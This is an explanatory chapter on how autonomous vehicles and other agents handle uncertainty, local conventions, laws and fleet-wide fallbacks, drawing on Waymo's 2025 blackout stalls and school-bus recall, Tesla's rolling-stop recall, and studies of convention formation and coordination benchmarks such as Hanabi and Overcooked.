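A power cut in San Francisco tested stopping and asking on a large scale. On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and it would wait for a reply.

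Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation rose sharply, and the backlog delayed replies and added to congestion. The company had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

At first Waymo would not tell the state regulator how many of its cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative called the information a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to the regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, but requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended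 its service at about 5:55.

The filing counts 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the figure overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. The figure also doesn't measure how long the cars blocked the road.

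According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters, including a crew on its way to the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. It also thinks the count is too low, because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

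Critics mostly blamed how Waymo ran its fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune that it was an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspected a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He also noticed that some cars were blocking one another, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argued that regulators need rules for remote assistance.

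On the whole, Waymo's cars had the right rule for a dark signal, and they followed it thousands of times. The failure was in the added precaution of asking a remote worker. Whether that precaution was worth having depends on how often a worker's answer changed what a car did, and neither of Waymo's accounts includes that figure.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as having no power. At a city hearing in March, its director of product management said the company could now tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the hearing adds that Waymo had introduced a system for prioritizing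 problems. The company declined to say how many cars each remote worker looks after.

### When every agent takes the same fallback

A stopped car is usually safe because the others can drive round it, and asking a question causes little delay because someone is free to answer. But when many agents have the same doubt at the same time, there may be no way round the stopped cars and no one free to answer.

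An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. Normally each moving car sends a request once every 100 minutes, so eight arrive per minute and the staff keep up. In a power cut, each moving car sends one every 50 minutes, so sixteen per minute arrive at first and a queue builds up. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 300 cars are waiting and the other 500 are sending ten requests a minute. Doubling how often moving cars ask has then increased the wait from very short to 30 minutes. In a real city, waits could be even longer, because stationary cars hold up others and give them new reasons to ask.

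Giving each agent a better threshold would not solve this. If several robots have already stopped in a corridor, one more may block it completely, raising the penalty for stopping from 2 to perhaps 6. By the earlier formula, a robot with even odds of choosing the right side should then pick one at random, since the average penalty for guessing is only 5. Each robot would be choosing its own best option, but the hospital would have several robots guessing at once. The designers need to act before stopping becomes so harmful, for example by giving robots places to wait out of the way or by withdrawing some early.

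Tests of one agent among people will not reveal the problem, because the agent never meets copies of itself facing the same uncertainty. Villin and colleagues include copies of the agent among its training partners, but their cooking game has only two players. A test for a fleet would have to expose hundreds of agents to the same uncertainty at once and record how many stop, how long they wait and whom they block.

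When many agents are uncertain about the same thing, one message can answer them all. Waymo's new system does this by telling its cars that the power is out, which can replace hundreds of separate questions. A wrong message would mislead every car at once, whereas separate answers are unlikely to all be wrong. It therefore makes sense to tell every car about the outage and leave each one to check whether its own junction is clear.

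Later events suggest that the wider problem remains. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, the city's mayor asked the state for proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents. He also cited reports that the manual controls meant for emergency workers had not worked properly. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several cars caused traffic jams when they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service. Days later, Waymo agreed to take its cars off the road before the next storm, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026).

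Withdrawing the cars early avoids both the queue and the blocked streets, but it requires advance warning, which is available for a storm but not for a substation fire. It also leaves people without transport. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping the cars away from major events could work for a while but not permanently, because a hospital technician, for example, may still need to get to work.

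## Deciding whether to follow a convention

An agent that knows the local convention can use it to predict what other people will do and to choose its own action. The prediction is always useful, but the agent sometimes has good reason not to follow the convention itself. Suppose drivers in one town let the first car turning left go ahead of the oncoming traffic when the lights turn green, although the traffic code gives the oncoming cars priority. A driverless car coming the other way should expect that turn and leave room for it, or it may hit someone, but it still has to decide separately whether to make such turns itself.

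An agent may be certain of a convention and still have good reason not to follow it. For example, a heavy hospital robot that is certain which side staff use may do better to stop if that side would take it too close to patients' beds.

### Predictability and respect for local practice

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. They asked what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason.

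One reason to follow a convention is that people hesitate less around a predictable car and are less likely to misread it. Several experts thought the way to be predictable was to obey the traffic rules. That works where people keep to the rules, but where they don't, other drivers will expect the behavior they usually see. One expert said a car also needs to understand how people informally break the rules so that it can respond safely when they do. Another warned that needless stopping and yielding disrupts traffic and frustrates other drivers.

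Respect for local practice is another reason to follow a convention. One expert wanted cars to adapt to local customs about who yields, and observed that Dutch and American cyclists may behave differently at pedestrian crossings even though both want to avoid harm. If so, the difference doesn't suggest that either group is careless, and a car that followed one group's custom everywhere would be imposing it on others without good reason.

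The argument for following local practice is strongest for true conventions, because the newcomer gives up little by joining in, whereas everyone else would have to relearn something to switch to the newcomer's way. It is much weaker for habits that are merely common.

### Unsafe and unlawful habits

The experts did not want cars to copy everything local drivers do. One said a car should obey the law at roundabouts even where people routinely ignore it. The same expert thought a car should match the speed of the surrounding traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be more dangerous. These views are consistent if safety comes first and the law is usually, but not always, the best guide to it. Across the interviews, Suryana and colleagues found that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and obedience to traffic rules as something that other considerations could override.

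The experts also watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The other lane was empty, but the car could not legally cross the solid double yellow lines to enter it, and no safe place to pass was in view. Only one expert, the only one with a background in automated vehicle law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake, partly because a queue creates other risks and a car close behind can make a cyclist uncomfortable.

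The researchers recruited the experts through their networks and referrals, so the answers don't represent the public's views. An opinion that overtaking is safer is also not evidence that it is. A regulator had already taken a stricter view of a similar case.

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose experimental driving software could roll through stop signs. The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs* reports that drivers who chose the software's "Average" or "Assertive" setting saw a warning that the car might do this. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, the car would roll through only when approaching a junction where every road had a stop sign, at less than 5.6 miles per hour and with a good view. It also had to detect no relevant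 moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and no road into the junction could have a speed limit above 30 miles per hour.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and went on only if the way was clear. Tesla acknowledges on its recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, though it knew of no crashes. Most states require a full stop, but federal law does not, according to The Drive. NHTSA instead cited a federal ban on selling vehicles with safety defects, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

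Many human drivers roll through stop signs, but the habit is not a convention in Lewis's sense. It saves a driver a few seconds whatever other drivers do, so nobody does it to match anyone else. Tesla's car rolled through only when it detected nobody nearby, so the usual reasons for conforming, coordinating with others and being predictable to them, did not apply. The only remaining reason was convenience, which had to be weighed against the legal duty to stop and the risk that the car had failed to detect someone.

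### People who do not know the convention

A convention can also be unfair to outsiders. In the invented town, a visitor with a green light expects to go first, and so does a pedestrian who learned to cross somewhere else. If 95 in 100 oncoming drivers are local, a car that turns left ahead of them usually saves time. The five visitors gain little from the convention, never agreed to it and bear most of the danger. An average over all drivers can still favour the turn, because many small savings can outweigh a few large risks.

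On fairness, the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed mentioned protecting vulnerable road users, not reserving safety features for people who can pay, and not creating lanes that only automated cars may use. None of these concerns covers a person who is at risk only because they don't know what locals expect.

A car can often protect such people by using the convention only to predict what other drivers will do. It leaves room for local drivers who turn early, and waits when it is the one turning left. Sometimes a local driver will pause to let it turn and both will wait, but this loses only a few seconds. This compromise doesn't work for conventions that every driver has to follow, such as which side of the road to drive on.

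### Silly rules

Some local practices solve no coordination problem. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare "silly rules", and contrasts them with important rules, which do have such an effect. For example, a hospital might require staff to wear their badges on the left, which, unlike the corridor convention, doesn't help anyone avoid a collision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules still carry information, which is a reason for an agent not to ignore them.

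People are more willing to rely on a group's important rules if they believe others will enforce them. But people may rarely break important rules, so a newcomer has few chances to see whether anyone objects. Silly rules provide many more chances. Suppose someone objects to 80% of breaches in a hospital that enforces its rules, and to 20% in one that doesn't. As in the corridor calculation, three objections in a row raise the probability that the hospital enforces its rules from 50% to 98%. If people break the hand-washing rule once a month and the badge rule once a day, the newcomer could see three objections in three days by watching the badge rule, instead of in three months by watching the hand-washing rule.

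Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a computer simulation. Groups with silly rules were better at keeping their members after a shock to confidence in the group's enforcement, provided the rules were easy enough to follow. A rule that takes an hour a day to follow is a lot of work for what it teaches members about one another.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) tested silly rules with reinforcement learning agents that foraged for berries and could punish one another for eating forbidden kinds. When the rules banned a harmless berry as well as a poisonous one, the agents learned to punish breaches and obey the bans more quickly and reliably. This supports the wider claim that silly rules can be useful, but here the benefit came from extra practice at enforcement, whereas the original argument is about what an observer can infer.

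Enforcement of silly rules is evidence that important rules are enforced only if the same people care about both, and a hospital that is strict about appearance may still be lax about infection. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance that a hospital enforces hand-washing. If the badge rule is enforced at 60% of hospitals that enforce hand-washing and 40% of those that don't, then knowing for certain that this hospital enforces the badge rule raises the probability for hand-washing only to 60%. Simulations can't establish how closely the two kinds of enforcement are related in real workplaces, so an agent should treat enforcement of silly rules as a clue and check whether important rules are enforced whenever it can.

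The argument gives an agent a modest reason to obey harmless local rules. If a hundred robots break a rule by wearing their badges on the right and nobody objects, staff may begin to doubt whether anyone enforces the other rules. Obeying the badge rule takes almost no effort and avoids this.

Silly rules are also useful in experiments. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 invented norms, such as writing more than 400 words, to test whether language models can learn a community's norms from its debates. The model is not told to follow the norm and is unlikely to have met it in training, so if it conforms, it has probably learned the norm from the community. A high score would be evidence that a model can find a norm, but not that it would refuse a harmful one.

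### The school-bus recall

When two sound reasons require opposite actions, an agent needs to know which takes priority. In the United States, drivers must stop and stay stopped when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign from its side to let children on or off. Waymo's driverless cars also had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In autumn 2025, this feature overrode the requirement to stay stopped for school buses.

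NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which sets out Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The feature was older, but the release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

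| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deployed the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then passed before the arm had retracted, in the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause |
| 30 October | A company safety committee approved an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updated every affected vehicle |
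| 2 December | Its safety board decided on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo knew of no collisions and of 12 citations related to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases and had asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Before the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had done so.

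A change in an agent's predictions can reverse its action even if nobody has changed its priorities. Suppose a self-driving car assigns a loss of 20 to holding up a priority vehicle and 10 to moving past a stopped school bus. If it estimates a 20% chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle, waiting has an expected loss of 4, which is less than 10, so it waits. If new software raises that estimate to 70%, the expected loss from waiting becomes 14, so it moves. Testing the prediction method alone might not reveal a problem, because the new estimates could be more accurate on average.

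A strict priority removes this weakness. If the car must stay still whenever the bus's stop arm is out, it won't go even if it estimates that it is badly impeding others. Waymo made a change of this kind, and its new software no longer put avoiding an obstruction above staying still for a school bus. Designers would still have to decide on exceptions, such as what the car should do if an ambulance behind it has no other way through.

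A strict rule also works only if the car can detect when it applies. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, after the fix. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car had the right priority but acted on a wrong answer, which is a risk for any agent that relies on asking.

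Five other vehicles also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. An agent that inferred the local practice from that street would have concluded that people drive past school buses. But Texas law requires drivers to stop, and children are at risk however many people ignore it. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Such figures can help in judging how much danger the cars added, but they don't justify copying the habit.

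On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, and that schools in Atlanta had recorded six in addition to Austin's 19. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations undercount such events, and the first known case in 2025 didn't lead to one. The later incidents don't prove that the new priority failed, because some may have had other causes, like the wrong answer in January.

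### An officer out of sight

The second recall concerned people who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall about two weeks later, on the same day as another over closed freeway lanes. California had barred its cars from the state's freeways shortly before. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

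A traffic officer's signal to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer from the car. A human driver remembers the signal, but a system that decides what to do from each camera image alone may go back to following the traffic light as soon as the officer is out of view. Waymo hasn't published enough to establish that its cars worked this way, but any agent that takes orders needs to remember them. It also needs a way to decide when an order has expired, or it could wait at the junction long after the officer has left.

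In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The gesture's meaning is a convention, so it stays the same whoever makes it, but the duty to obey depends on the person's authority. A car that understands the gesture but can't tell whether the person has authority could obey a prankster and drive into cross traffic. A car that recognises an officer but doesn't understand the gesture could know that it must obey without knowing what the officer wants.

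The table separates these parts, using the test of whether the agent should change its behaviour if everyone else did the opposite.

| Behaviour | Main reason for it | If everyone else did the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping fully at a stop sign | Law in most US states | Still stop |
| Staying stopped for a school bus | Law and children's safety | Still stay stopped |
| Treating an extended arm as the signal to stop | Convention, fixed by law | Use the signal that others used |
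| Obeying an officer at a junction | Authority | Still obey |
| Treating a raised palm as "stop" | Convention | Use the gesture's local meaning |
| Choosing who goes first through a narrow gap, where no rule applies | Convention | Switch |

Conventions supply much of the information that laws and orders depend on. An agent should readily adopt the local meaning of a signal, but it has no similar reason to copy a local habit of ignoring the signal.

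### When many identical agents join

One newcomer hardly affects a convention by following or breaking it, but a fleet can change it. Suryana and colleagues point out that human drivers settle awkward cases one at a time, while the designers of automated vehicles have to build a trade-off into every vehicle. The school-bus fault spread in the same way, through one software release.

Suppose staff in a large hospital have always kept left, and the management adds robots that always keep right. People can't tell who is coming round a corner, so they choose a side in advance. Each remembers which side the last three people or robots they met took, and uses the side that most of them took. Let f be the share of encounters that are with a robot, and q the share in which the other party keeps right. A person then keeps right with probability 3q² − 2q³, and the hospital settles down when

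q = f + (1 − f)(3q² − 2q³)

If robots make up 10% of encounters, staff still keep left about 93% of the time. If robots make up more than one ninth (about 11%), all the staff end up keeping right. When people remember five encounters instead of three, this threshold rises to about one sixth. A minority of robots can change the convention because each person they influence goes on to influence others.

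By the same arithmetic, if the robots always keep left and the staff all try to switch to the right, a fleet above the tipping point will gradually return the staff to the left. Designers who make every robot follow the convention may therefore preserve a practice that people want to abandon, unless someone updates the robots too.

Real people would often notice that they were facing a robot and might learn a separate convention for robots, which would protect their own. They can also discuss the problem, unlike the people in this example. Still, the example suggests that fleet designers should consider what happens if all the robots act alike, and should not count encounters between their own robots as evidence of what people do. An agent that tries to lead one partner to a better convention is only making a suggestion, but a large fleet doing the same could make the choice for everyone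 in the building.

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game, in which two agents at a time try to choose the same name and any agent can be paired with any other. Shared conventions emerged from these pairings without central direction, and the group could favour particular names even when its members showed no such bias individually.

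They also added committed minorities, agents that always used an alternative name. Such a minority could move the rest of the population to its convention. A fleet of robots with a fixed policy is similar, because it keeps doing the same thing however often others fail to match it.

Agents usually meet some partners far more often than others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) therefore placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each agent was linked to three neighbours. In every round, two linked agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last two, five or ten interactions. The study tested eight networks in 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each.

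Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call centralised, had longer paths and mostly tighter local clusters. The table shows how often pairs matched near the end and how long the number of letters in use took to settle near its final level.

| Network | Interactions remembered | Pairs that matched | Rounds to settle |
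|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks and greatly sped it up in centralised ones. But centralised networks with long memories settled without agreeing, as their clusters soon fixed on different letters and kept them. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more letters than decentralised ones at each memory length.

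Pairs of agents can coordinate well while the population stays divided between conventions. A developer who measures only how often agents match their usual neighbours might think the whole population shares one convention, then discover otherwise after moving an agent to a different cluster.

The agents' choices mostly fitted a simple rule: pick the letter that recent partners have used most. This is close to the rule the staff follow in the hospital calculation. When two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were shown 240 of the recorded histories, each made the same choice as Gemini about 95% of the time. The behaviour is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not repeat the full simulations with the other two, and all three are well behind current models.

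Neither study tested groups of people. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert say they study language models in their own right, not as stand-ins for people. They note that some experiments on human cooperation found that a medium-length memory worked best, whereas in theirs longer memory consistently left more conventions in use. People can explain themselves, appeal to a rule or complain to a manager, but the agents in the network study could only choose a letter. The results are therefore better evidence about fleets of artificial agents that coordinate with one another than about whether a fleet would change what hospital staff do.

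Agents that linked otherwise separate clusters matched their partners less often than others in the same network, and the disadvantage was greater when agents remembered five or ten interactions than when they remembered two. The linking agents received conflicting evidence and, with a longer memory, kept more of it. A delivery robot that serves every ward in a hospital is in a similar position. If the wards have different conventions, the robot would do better to keep a separate record for each than to search for one practice that fits the whole hospital.

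## Testing with simulated partners and models of human play

Developers can test an agent for convention errors before deployment by pairing it with simulated partners. These cost little, can repeat the same behaviour as often as a test requires, and can't get hurt in a clash. But a poor score alone doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a hospital robot often clashes with simulated staff. It may steer badly, and so clash whichever side it takes. It may steer well but follow the wrong convention, or adapt so slowly that it learns the right side only after many clashes. It may also have an unsafe fallback, such as stopping in a doorway whenever it is unsure. Each fault needs a different repair, so the test has to tell them apart.

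A lack of skill can also look like a wrong convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always work out which animal she saw. The researchers trained ten pairs in self-play. Each Bob learned only about the bulbs lit by his own Alice's favourite buttons, so he failed with a different Alice. A Bob who practised with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. The other Bobs failed because they had seen too few situations, not because any conventions conflicted.

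### Reading a cross-play matrix

Suppose four policies from separate training runs meet one another in a simulated corridor. The invented scores below are clean passages out of ten.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If X_ij is the score of policies i and j together and n is the number of policies, the average self-play and cross-play scores are

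SP = (1/n) Σᵢ X_ii

XP = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_i≠j X_ij

Here SP is 35/4 = 8.75 and XP is 44/12, or about 3.67. Researchers often report only these two numbers and the gap between them.

The diagonal is the better place to start. D scores 5 with its own copy, so it lacks skill, and its other scores are poor evidence about conventions. Without D, SP rises to 10 and XP stays at 3.67. Among the remaining agents, A and B work well together and C works with neither, so A and B probably keep to one side and C to the other. ConventionPlay uses patterns like this to group its training partners.

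The average XP score doesn't show how scores differ between pairs. It would also be 3.67 if A, B and C all scored 3.67 with one another, and then the cause might be unfamiliar situations, as it was for the Bobs. Developers can check this by letting each policy practise with a copy of itself in situations that arise when different policies play together. If cross-play scores then improve a lot, conventions were probably not the main problem.

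Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a few training runs can miss a whole cluster. They trained eight policies for each of their variants of Other-Play, and in one variant three of the eight were noticeably weak. Of the 28 possible pairs in that variant, 18 would include at least one weak policy, so a low average could have little to do with conventions. Each policy also appears in seven of the pairs, so the 28 scores are not independent. To estimate the uncertainty properly, they used each policy in only one pair per variant.

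Even a careful matrix can't establish that a convention is the local one, because policies that all keep left also score well together.

### Two buildings with opposite conventions

A paired test would fill this gap. Developers would run the agent in two simulated environments that differ only in their convention, then compare the results. This design is a proposal based on the failures above, not an established benchmark.

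The invented results below are for five robots, each with 20 encounters in a building where staff keep left and 20 in one where staff keep right. The simulated staff always follow their convention and never make room for a robot on the wrong side.

| Robot | Clashes, keep-left building | Clashes, keep-right building, first ten encounters | Clashes, keep-right building, last ten | Stops in each building |
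|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps left | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Starts on the left, switches after one clash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts on the left, switches after eight clashes | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Knows the local side but steers badly | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Four of the five robots have no clashes in the keep-left building, though only one of them adapts quickly. A developer who tested only there could not tell a robot that had learned the convention from one whose default already matched it. Averaging the results from the two buildings would also hide differences between robots, because the robot that always keeps left averages ten clashes per building, and so would one that tossed a coin at every encounter.

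*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) describes tests for Overcooked that an agent was supposed to pass only by remembering how its partner had behaved. A planning program with almost no memory passed 75% of them, evidently because its ordinary behaviour was right for most of those partners.

The two environments need to match in everything else, including how many chances the agent gets to watch people. Otherwise the agent might recognise the keep-right building by, say, its floor colour. Developers can check for this by swapping such features between the buildings and repeating the test. They should also clear the agent's memory between buildings, then repeat the test without clearing it to see how the agent copes when the convention changes. A third building, where people pass on either side at random, would show what the agent does when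 there is no convention. In that building, developers should record where the agent stops and whom it blocks, as well as how often it clashes.

Some existing material would suit a paired test, in which the same agent faces two groups with conflicting conventions. A new agent could join two groups from Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic simulation that drive on opposite sides of the road. A coding agent could work on both Django and Flask, which have conflicting rules about issue numbers in commit messages. If it were tested only on Django, an agent that always adds the number would appear to know the local rule.

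### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

None of this requires partners who behave like people, but a developer will also want to know how an agent copes with conventions that people use. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tests agents with human proxies in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A third mistaken play ends the game with a score of 0.

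The researchers collected 147,621 two- and three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. They first trained models by behavioural cloning. These clones coped badly with unfamiliar situations, and when they played with their own copies, between 11% and 18% of two-player games and at least 66% of three-player games ended with a score of 0. The researchers then let the clones improve through self-play, while penalising them for moving away from human habits. Training minimised

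(1 − λ) L_RL + λ D(π_clone, π_proxy)

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the proxy plays better. D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's, and λ sets the balance between L_RL and D. The finished proxies scored 0 in fewer than one game in 200. The two-player proxies still predicted a person's exact action 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than the clones, and they gave hints about as often as people do.

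Entrants get only 3,079 of the games to learn from. The proxies and the other games stay private, which makes it hard to tune an agent to them. A team must register its evaluation in advance and then gets a single run of 1,000 games, which keeps it from testing dozens of agents and reporting only the luckiest result. The table gives the researchers' own two-player baselines.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
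|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone refined by reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told them | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 |

For comparison, the proxies averaged 22.76 with one another. Off-belief learning came close to that without human data. The best response to a clone reached 22.59 when the researchers trained the clone on the full private dataset, so most of its shortfall in the table comes from training the clone on few games.

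Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, which suggests that most of its games went fairly well and a minority scored very low. DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in early 2025, scored 0 in at least half its games, even with a description of the conventions. Its remaining games must have averaged about 20 or more to give a mean of 9.91. It played only 100 games, and current models may do much better. In the three-player game it had the highest score of any baseline, 14.62, but there was no off-belief agent to compare it with.

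In an optional second part of the challenge, agents predict what people did in games the agents have not seen. Of the baselines, the plain clone predicted best but played worst. It had learned what people usually do, but not how to recover when a game departed from the usual pattern.

Scores also depend on the proxy. In Hu and colleagues' original study, level 4 of off-belief learning scored 16.76 with a different model of human play, about four points lower than in the challenge. A score of 21 with one proxy therefore doesn't show how well an agent works with people in general.

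All the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of techniques that players on the site learn. The researchers point out that players combine these techniques in many ways, so the proxies do not all reflect one rigid strategy. But the games still come from one community, so an agent that had memorised its conventions could score very well without being able to learn any others, just as the keep-left robot does well in the keep-left building. A paired version of the challenge would need a second set of proxies, trained on games between people who use hints differently.

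### Tests in Overcooked

A Hanabi score is hard to trace to a particular mistake. Knott and colleagues instead wrote small tests of single situations in Overcooked, much as software engineers test parts of a program. In some tests, the right action hardly depends on the partner. For example, the agent should deliver a finished soup that someone has left on a counter. In others, a stubborn partner is carrying soup and the agent has to move out of the way. In one that requires memory, the partner has stopped playing and the agent should take over their jobs.

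None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Starting practice games from situations in recorded human play helped the agents pass more tests, but their average reward with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at average reward would have rejected a change that made the agents more reliable in unusual situations.

These tests cover skill, adaptation and some kinds of fallback, but barely cover conventions. Knott and colleagues discarded situations where the right action was ambiguous. For example, if a partner is empty-handed, the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner likes to work. They suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable actions. A stricter, paired test would have the agent first watch a partner who usually fetches dishes in one trial and a partner who usually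 fetches onions in the other. The agent would pass only if it fetched the other item in both trials.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, concentrate on finding a better range of test partners. Each partner earns the normal reward for the game plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, so one might have an extra incentive to handle plates. The researchers also train an approximate best response to each partner. They select partners whose best responses differ, because two cooks can behave differently and still need the same help. Their measure of variety is the determinant of a table of similarities. For two best responses with similarity s, where each has a similarity of 1 with itself, the determinant is

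1 − s²

This is 1 if the two have nothing in common and 0 if they are the same.

The best responses also give a fairer way to score an agent, because 60 points is poor with a partner whose best response earns 200 but excellent with one whose best response earns 60. Wang and colleagues report that their results in Overcooked agree with an experiment on people. However, they describe behaviour by counting events, and cooks who circle a counter in opposite directions may pick up and deliver the same things. Unless designers count the direction as an event, the method could treat those two conventions as one.

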